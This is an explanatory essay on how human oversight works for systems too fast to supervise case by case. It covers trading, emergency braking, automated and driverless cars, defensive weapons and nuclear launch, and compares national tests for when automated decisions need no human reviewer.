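The alert came too late for any human to act on. It left the operator 0.2 seconds, less time than people need to press a button when they are waiting for a signal. If the software had sounded the alert as soon as it detected the emergency, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds, which is still less than the 1.5 seconds people typically take to react to a surprise.

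A driver watching the road would have had more time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and from then on Herzberg was where an attentive driver would normally look. According to the NTSB, such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. A typical reaction to a surprise would have left 0.4 seconds to spare. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. A television show had been streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. But the NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

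Uber delayed braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the danger persisted after that and the software's permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency brake during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that brake switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real brake might have done worse. However, in a test on a closed track, the brake also prevented the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

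The safety driver was therefore a reasonable addition to the automatic brake but a poor replacement for it. She might have recognised a pedestrian whom the software had misclassified, but she could not act in the last second and a half, when the brake could. Uber gave up the brake and relied on a person who had to be watching well before then.

After the crash, Uber stopped holding back emergency braking, left Volvo's system on, and put two people in each car. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. At the lower speed, the car would have taken about 6.6 seconds to travel from the curve to the crash site instead of 3.9. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, uses the crash to argue that the law should require developers to test whether human oversight can succeed. Even a calculation on paper would have helped here, because Uber knew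 that its software would wait a full second before alerting the operator.

### Human control of nuclear launch

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A president who wanted to launch American missiles before incoming ones destroyed them might have less than ten minutes to decide. This decision would be an obvious one to automate if short deadlines always justified leaving out the human.

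In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint statement was political and included no means of verification.

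In 2019, the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated response system based on AI, because new weapons might leave a president too little time to respond. They feared that an enemy who expected to win by striking quickly would be more tempted to attack.

A few minutes is very little time to decide how to respond to a missile warning, but it is far more than the fraction of a second available to a driver. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt a computer's report of five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning. His case shows that a few minutes is long enough for a person to think, though one good judgement does not prove that people are reliable under such pressure.

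The deadline is also partly a choice. A president who waits may lose some weapons, but a country with missiles on submarines can still retaliate after an attack.

The most important difference from the car is that if nobody decides in time, the car keeps moving towards the child, while the missile stays in its silo. If failing to brake for a real pedestrian is 200 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake by itself whenever the chance that the pedestrian is real exceeds about 0.5%. If launching on a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as failing to launch before a real attack arrives, an automatic launch makes sense only when the chance of a real attack exceeds 99.9%, and a warning system that can mistake clouds for missiles is a poor basis for that much certainty. Lowther and McGiffin would presumably choose a different ratio, since they think a slow response makes an attack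 more likely.

Requiring the president to approve a launch offers little protection if the president sees only an AI system's conclusion that an attack has begun. The president may have time to approve the launch but not to discover that the system is wrong. The American commitment of 2022 is stronger than a promise about the final order alone because it also covers the actions that inform the president's decision.

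## What the law requires of systems too fast to supervise

Governments require human approval for a nuclear launch, even though the decision must be made quickly. They long ago stopped requiring it in share trading, emergency braking and air defence, where a machine that had to wait for permission would be useless. People still have oversight duties, but they carry out most of them before the machine starts or after it has acted. Many of these systems follow fixed rules and would hardly count as AI, but their regulators have had years to learn what can replace approval, and some of the replacements have failed badly.

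### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

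Knight's order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. When orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders were complete.

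The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Nobody could have approved each trade, but 45 minutes is long enough for a person to notice a runaway program and halt it. The router's speed therefore doesn't explain why the losses went on for so long.

From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position build up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading.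 In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

An automatic limit would have been much quicker. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. If these positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the router within one second. A limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business, since the account also held other positions, but even a $100 million limit would have taken effect after about 40 seconds.

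Knight had therefore relied on live supervision without giving the supervisors a usable display, a rule for when to act, or a safe way to stop. It had also failed to learn enough from an earlier, smaller loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

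### Limits and stop functions in trading

Knight was already breaking a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that the rule required a stronger statement.

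Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the firm lost in the accident. The prospect of such a loss should have been a stronger incentive than the fine, but Knight's managers evidently did not foresee the loss, so the law has to make firms look for such dangers.

EU law is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, sets out how investment firms must control trading algorithms before, during and after use. Before an order leaves the firm, automatic controls must check its price, value and volume, and must limit how many messages the firm sends to the exchange. The firm must also cap how often an algorithm may repeat a strategy. Once the algorithm reaches the cap, the system must switch itself off until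 a designated employee switches it on again. This replaces approval before action with approval to continue past a set point. A sensible cap would probably have stopped Power Peg almost at once.

The European Commission requires firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Both the trader in charge and risk staff independent of that trader must do this, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in five seconds, which would hurt a broker but not ruin it.

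The regulation also requires a stop function, which it calls kill functionality. The firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it is connected to. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades or stop a faulty algorithm from sending new orders. The European Commission notes that a firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order if withdrawal is to be effective. Knight's technicians did not know what was responsible for its orders, and acting on a guess made the problem worse.

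The European Commission requires the firm to assess and validate its own controls every year. Risk staff write the validation report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must also run stress tests, in which its systems have to cope with twice the heaviest load of the previous six months.

These rules have not prevented every accident. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but made a typing error and created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day. It sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices across Europe fell sharply. Britain had kept the EU's rules after leaving, and its regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million in 2024. They found that no hard limit had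 rejected the whole basket, that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and that staff monitoring trading escalated the alerts too slowly.

Still, Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken basket because it had two safeguards that Knight lacked. Automatic limits stopped more than half, and the algorithm worked slowly enough for a person to stop most of the rest.

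### Brakes that do not wait for the driver

A trading firm may use fast algorithms if it controls them, but US law requires carmakers to install emergency braking that acts without the driver. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127. As adopted, it requires nearly all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029. If the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead at up to 145 km/h or a pedestrian at up to 73 km/h, it must warn the driver and brake without waiting for the driver to respond.

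The standard also bars manufacturers from giving drivers a control whose only purpose is to disable the automatic brake, except in police vehicles. This makes sense if the brake is there to compensate for the driver's judgement, since a driver annoyed by a false alarm might otherwise switch it off and not have it when it is needed.

People control the brake mainly by deciding beforehand how cautious it should be. Too much caution will cause rear-end collisions and too little will let the car hit pedestrians, so NHTSA tests for both mistakes. The car must stop for a dummy pedestrian in daylight and in the dark, but it must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when it drives between two parked cars. The main US association of carmakers warned that the standard would make cars brake much earlier than drivers expect and that other cars would hit them from behind. In January 2025 it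 sued to overturn the standard. The two sides disagree about how cautious the brake should be, but neither wants the driver to approve each stop.

False braking happens, and a software fault can spread it to thousands of cars at once. After a Tesla update in October 2021, some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day and recalled nearly 12,000 vehicles, which it repaired with new software. Later review worked quickly because Tesla could send the repair over the same connection that had spread the fault.

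### Ten seconds to take over

Lawmakers have to decide how much to expect from the driver of a car that steers as well as brakes by itself. UN Regulation 157, which the EU, Japan and many other countries apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The original 2021 version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023.

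If the system reaches the end of what it can handle, for example because the motorway is about to end, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. Within four seconds, the request must become more urgent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still does not respond, the system slows the car to a stop with its hazard lights on, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to do so, unless there is a severe fault.

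The average driver in the experiments on takeover time needed less than ten seconds, but the slowest needed more. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. To deal with slow drivers, the regulation requires the system to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake, and to be able to stop the car without the driver's help.

The system requests a takeover only for problems it can predict. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve by itself. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver would have avoided. The regulation models this driver as needing 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 to brake. It uses the human as a benchmark for the system rather than as its supervisor, which avoids the mistake Uber made in Tempe, where the software left an emergency to a person who had no time to deal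 with it.

### Remote supervisors for driverless cars

A 2021 German law allows vehicles with no driver on board to operate in areas that the authorities have approved, provided that a human supervisor, whom the law calls the "technical supervision", is available remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously or drive by remote control.

The supervisor has four main duties. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor must assess and may approve. For example, a delivery van might block the lane so that the only way past crosses a solid line. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving as soon as the vehicle signals that this is necessary, evaluate the vehicle's reports on its condition, and, if it has stopped because of a problem, contact the passengers and make the scene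 safe.

The law deals with the time-window test by requiring the vehicle to alert its supervisor early enough for a decision. Whenever the vehicle cannot drive on safely, it must bring itself to a safe stop without waiting for that decision. It must also refuse any manoeuvre the supervisor orders that would endanger someone. A human can therefore always stop the vehicle but cannot force it to move, which is sensible as long as standing still is the safer option.

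The safer option is not always clear, and a built-in response that is reasonable for nearly every collision can be wrong for an unusual one. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is normally the safe response to a minor crash, so the car did that, dragging her about six metres beneath it. A person on board would almost certainly have got out to look. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

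Remote supervision can also fail because too many vehicles need it at once. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights, Waymo's driverless taxis sent remote staff a surge of requests to confirm that they could cross. Many of the cars waited so long for an answer that they blocked junctions. If one supervisor looks after 20 vehicles that each need a minute of help every two hours, the supervisor is busy for 10 minutes in an hour. If a power cut makes each vehicle need that help every five minutes, the same supervisor faces four hours of work per hour. A rule that requires a supervisor therefore achieves little unless the operator has enough supervisors to handle a surge in requests.

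### Which weapons the Pentagon excuses from senior review

Time pressure is worse in air defence because the attacker sets the pace and tries to make it too fast for the defender. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not prohibit them, contrary to many news reports. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the armed forces may use it.

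Some defensive weapons need no senior review. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). They must also be defending a staffed base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack uses so many missiles or drones that the defenders cannot deal with them one by one. A typical exempt weapon would be a warship's automatic gun that shoots at incoming missiles.

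The exemption relieves developers of senior review but not of human oversight. They must still test the weapon realistically and have lawyers review it, and the department must document why the exemption applies. The operator must be able to end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this ability to monitor and halt an engagement separates supervised weapons from fully autonomous ones. The controls must clearly show what the weapon will do by itself, what the operator must do, and how to switch each function on and off. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request the operator's input.

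During a salvo, the operator may only have time to stop a weapon after its first mistake, which might prevent a second.

The U.S. Department of Defense has widened the exemption since 2012, when it covered only the defence of manned bases and platforms. The 2023 version added the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is neither time-critical nor large. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Speed is a good reason to let a weapon protect a crew without waiting for approval, but it does not explain why a weapon that protects an empty vehicle against a slow attack should be exempt from a review done months or years before any fighting.

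Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping waivers from senior review and leaving key terms ambiguous. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review for urgent military need, though a law passed for the 2026 financial year now requires the department to notify Congress when this happens. The least precise term is the central one, the "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" that all autonomous weapons must allow. The US government has said that "appropriate" can differ between weapons and situations. This flexibility makes the rule hard to violate, though some is unavoidable in a rule that covers both guns on ships and submarine-hunting drones.

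### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

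The Tornado's crew died even though people had made the decision to fire. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile because of its flight path, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The Patriot's crew thought they were under attack and launched. The inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a wider picture of the aircraft nearby.

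The Hornet's case was different. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that the radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, intending to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready. The officer would have had a moment to reconsider if someone had checked the mode.

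A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. It noted that the Patriots had instead faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate matters. The Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but those two were nearly a fifth of the eleven targets they engaged. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

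The exemption in today's directive would probably not have prevented either shootdown. Operators supervise the Patriot, which defends against attacks that leave little time to respond, and both aircraft counted as materiel targets under the directive, although people were inside them. They might have survived if the system had used a narrower definition of an anti-radar missile, if the radios had worked, or if operators had routinely reserved automatic mode for attacks too large to handle any other way.

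### Control at the design stage

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Santoro, who made a similar case about police dispatch, argues that human approval is least reliable in the situations where people most want it. In his example, a report links a threat to a white van, and a soldier who sees one has to judge from its movements and surroundings whether it carries explosives or a family. Santoro reasons that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and if they are not, a frightened and tired soldier should not rely on them either.

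He adds that any decision procedure has to balance missed threats against innocent deaths. Where to strike that balance is a question of law and policy, which commanders should settle in advance instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, and step in if it is. Engineers, buyers and commanders would also be responsible, in proportion to their fault.

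The Tornado case supports much of this argument. The classification criteria were wrong before the battery arrived in Kuwait, and a human decision at the last moment did not correct them. But Santoro assumes an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses". A Patriot crew with working communications could have asked whether a British aircraft was due to land. The Defense Science Board's advice to involve operators more makes sense because a person with a separate source of information can add something that better software cannot. Monitoring for general failure, meanwhile, works only if somebody acts on the pattern in time. By the evening of 24 March, the Patriots had destroyed one friendly aircraft and locked on to another, but nine days later they still shot down the Hornet and killed its pilot.

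### The American rules under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Annual review suits a fast-moving technology, but it also gives each administration frequent opportunities to loosen the exemptions. In June, Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking the defence secretary how the new version would protect American troops from friendly fire.

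Congress has considered writing some of the safeguards into law so that the Pentagon could not change them by itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill, completed by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, which would help it notice a pattern like the Patriots' before someone else is killed. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate text does not specify what human judgement would look like.

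Suppliers have tried to set their own limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. A contractual limit lasts only while the customer can neither switch suppliers nor force the supplier to give in.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

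No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, but countries have discussed special rules since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, and that a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't settle whether the instrument will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

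The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia prevented formal negotiations all week, so the delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Supporters of firm rules, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, made concessions in the final hours because they feared the talks would produce nothing. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

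For at least two more years, each country will mostly set its own limits on its autonomous weapons. Regulators can fine a trading firm or order a carmaker to issue a recall, but an army that exempts its own weapons from review answers mainly to its own government.

### What people do in each field

The duties below come from the US and EU trading rules, the US braking standard as adopted in 2024, UN Regulation 157, the German law of 2021 and the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive.

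| Field | Before operation | During operation | After operation | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Test algorithms and set limits on orders and capital | Watch alerts, cancel orders, switch a halted system back on | Review the controls every year and have senior management approve or certify them | Knight's limit was not connected to its order router |
| Emergency braking | Decide how cautious the brake should be and test for missed and false stops | Drive normally; the brake does not wait for approval | Investigate false stops, recall cars and correct the software | A Tesla update caused false braking |
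| Automated driving on motorways | Approve the system and the conditions in which it may drive | Stay awake and take over on request, with at least ten seconds' notice except after a severe fault | Use recorded data to establish whether the driver or the system was in control | In Tempe, before any such rule applied, the software alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Driverless cars | Approve the vehicle and its operating area; train remote supervisors | Release unusual manoeuvres, switch off the automated driving, help passengers | Inspect vehicles regularly and examine stored data | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over; Waymo's remote staff fell behind in a power cut |
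| Defensive weapons | Test the weapon, review its legality, train operators, limit its targets and area | Monitor engagements and end those that go wrong | Watch for new risks and repeat tests after changes | Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft |

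## Whether the stakes are low enough to do without a human

An air-defence crew needs oversight duties because a mistake can kill a pilot. A spam filter's mistakes usually waste a few minutes of someone's time. Many people would let the filter run without an overseer, even though a person would have plenty of time to intervene, because they think review should prevent enough harm to justify the time and money it takes. That principle is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to establish which systems it covers, particularly when the organisation that saves money by skipping review also estimates the harm.

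### What review costs and what it prevents

Suppose an e-mail provider's filter moves a million messages a day to its customers' spam folders. If employees took five seconds to check each one, the work would take about 1,390 hours a day, or 174 eight-hour shifts. At 20 euros an hour, that is about 27,800 euros a day, or 2.8 cents per message. Checking a decision is worth this cost only if

chance of an error × chance that the reviewer corrects it × harm avoided by correcting it > cost of the check

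If one in 1,000 filtered messages is genuine and the employees rescue 80% of those, they rescue 800 messages a day at about 35 euros each. Losing a newsletter does far less than 35 euros' worth of harm. A full calculation would also subtract the harm from spam they released by mistake. The employees would also have to read other people's mail, which many customers would probably dislike more than losing an occasional message.

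The result depends heavily on how often the filter is wrong. If one filtered message in ten were genuine, each genuine message would cost only 35 cents to recover, and the provider should hire reviewers or, more sensibly, get a better filter.

It also matters whether people can undo an error. Customers can open their spam folders and recover a misfiled message themselves, so an employee who finds it first only gets it to them sooner. If the filter deleted messages immediately, a job offer might be lost for good. A provider whose filter deletes messages could help its customers more by adding a spam folder than by hiring 174 reviewers.

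Doubling the number of messages doubles both the errors and the checking, so the case for reviewing each message doesn't change with the number of people affected. But the case for oversight that takes the same amount of work at any volume gets stronger as more people are affected. One employee can check a random sample of 1,000 filtered messages in under an hour and a half, whether the filter handles a million a day or a billion. The sample would normally contain about one genuine message. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, the sample would contain about 50, and the employee could raise the alarm the same day.

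Low stakes are a much better argument against approval before action than against later review. But a legal duty of oversight also requires training, records and inspections. If a company uses 200 minor AI tools and has to spend 20 hours a year documenting the oversight of each, the total is 4,000 hours a year, more than two full-time employees work. A legislator can reasonably exempt such tools and trust the company to check samples of their output in its own interest, since customers leave a provider that loses their mail.

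### Three meanings of "niche"

People who call a service "niche" may mean that it performs a narrow task, has few users, or does little harm. Only the last of these is a good reason to run it without human oversight.

In BetaNews' *Working with AI*, Marc Warner, who heads the AI company Faculty, wants humans to make high-stakes decisions with AI support. But where a use is well defined and the data are plentiful and structured, he thinks people can set the rules and audit the results without intervening in individual decisions. His example is a Faculty system that detects terrorist propaganda online with 94% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.005%.

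How strongly those figures support doing without a human depends on how many videos the platform receives. Suppose it receives a million a day, of which 100 are propaganda, and the system finds 94 of them. At that false-positive rate, it also flags 50 innocent videos, so more than a third of its 144 flags are wrong, even though it misjudges only one innocent video in 20,000. Someone who spent two minutes on each flagged video could check them all in under five hours, so the platform could easily have a person make each decision. With 100 million videos a day, the same checks would take 480 hours, and Warner's argument becomes much stronger.

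Software with a narrow task can also do great harm. In 2020 California's unemployment office used software from Thomson Reuters that only scored claims for signs of fraud. CalMatters (2025) reported that the office then paused benefits for 1.1 million people between Christmas and New Year. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of the claims, more than half, were legitimate.

Having few users is an even weaker reason for an exemption. If a hospital uses software to plan radiation treatment for 30 patients a year with a rare tumour, a wrong dose could be fatal, and a specialist who spends an hour checking each plan needs less than one working week a year. The small number of patients also makes review more necessary, because a fault that affects one in 30 would appear only about once a year, and the hospital would be slow to recognise a pattern.

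Spam filters serve a great many people and still need little supervision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* exempts them from the country's rules on automated decisions, along with software that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. The legal definition in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) also excludes spam filters, along with firewalls, antivirus software and calculators. Such lists are quick to apply, but they sort tools by type rather than by the harm an error could do in a particular setting. At an office that accepts asylum appeals by e-mail, a spam filter could block an appeal and make someone miss the deadline and lose the right to stay.

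### Canada's test: the size of the impact

Legislators have tried several ways of separating decisions that need a person from those that do not. Canada's federal government measures the expected impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It defines four levels:

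| Level | Impact | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse |
| IV | Very high | Perpetual and irreversible |

Under the 2023 version of the directive, decisions at levels I and II "may be rendered without direct human involvement". At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision.

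The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to improve transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between levels II and III but proposed that people at levels I and II take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. Under that proposal, systems at these levels would be exempt only from human review of every decision.

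Departments determine their level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the May 2026 version, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% means level I, up to 50% level II, and up to 75% level III.

The weights are debatable. The questions about effects on people's rights, health and finances, and on the environment, are together worth at most 52 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. In theory, a system with the worst possible effects but no points elsewhere would score 31%, which puts it at level II, where no human decision is required. A real system like this would almost certainly score points in other areas, but perhaps not enough to reach level III.

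Departments can also lower their score by 15% if they earn at least 80% of the points for safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A project with 98 points, or 58%, would then drop to 49%, which moves it from level III to level II. The reduction is fair if the safeguards catch the errors a human decision-maker would have caught. An audit trail might help with that, but encrypting applicants' data will not reveal that the system wrongly refused someone a permit.

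### Germany's test: whether anything is left to judge

In German administrative law, full automation depends on whether the decision requires judgement. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (a choice between lawful outcomes) nor a margin of assessment (leeway in judging whether a loosely worded condition is met).

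Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* similarly allows public broadcasters to send fully automated notices about the broadcasting fee, which nearly every household pays, as long as the notices involve neither of those two kinds of judgement.

The argument that an official has nothing to add when the law allows only one result depends on the facts being correct. If a database fails to show that someone in a flat already pays the fee, the software will apply the rule correctly and still reach the wrong result. The legal study *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* notes that the authority's duty to investigate the facts therefore also applies to automated procedures.

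Section 35a bars full automation where an authority has discretion, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. A fixed income limit can end a family's only support without any official exercising discretion. An authority that may waive a ten-euro late fee for hardship does have discretion, so it cannot fully automate the waiver, although very little is at stake. The section also requires a law permitting the automation, which partly makes up for the lack of a test for harm, because legislators can refuse permission where mistakes would be serious.

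### The insurance test: whom the decision hurts

Several US states let software approve health insurance coverage for medical care, but not refuse it. A 2025 Texas law prohibits companies that review requests for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Since January 2025, software in California may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a doctor or another qualified professional may assess. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such refusals personally and exercise independent judgement.

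This division saves doctors a lot of work. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests a day and a doctor needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them all would take about 1,670 hours. If the software approves 9,000 of them, doctors need about 170 hours for the rest, and most patients get an answer immediately.

The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. A wrong approval mainly costs money for the insurer that chose the software, while a wrong refusal may harm the health of a patient who had no say in that choice. A wrong approval can also hurt the patient when the care itself is harmful, as with an unnecessary back operation, which software could approve as readily as a useful one.

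Outside insurance, it is often unclear which outcome is safe. When a parole board releases someone by mistake, strangers may suffer. The imaginary bank's fraud filter harms customers both when it blocks their payments and when it lets a thief empty their accounts. The test works only where one of the two answers rarely hurts anyone except the organisation that gives it.

### South Korea's test: the field of use

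South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it is used in a listed field and may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists ten fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and lending, eligibility for public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add more by decree. Businesses that provide such systems must have people manage and supervise them, but the Act does not require a person to approve each decision.

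A company can quickly check a list of fields to see whether the rules may apply to it, which is why the EU's AI Act also relies on one. The requirement of a significant effect exempts trivial tools, such as software that assigns parking spaces at a hospital. But a harmful use in a field that nobody thought to list also remains exempt until the government notices it.

| Test | No human need decide or supervise if | A case that the test handles badly |
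|---|---|---|
| Canada (2023 version) | The system scores at level I or II | Severe effects on people, with a low score in every other area |
| Germany | A law permits automation and leaves nothing to judge | A fixed rule that stops a family's only income |
| US state insurance laws | The decision approves the care that the patient asked for | Approval of a needless operation |
| South Korea | The system has no significant effect or is outside the listed fields | A dangerous use that nobody has listed yet |

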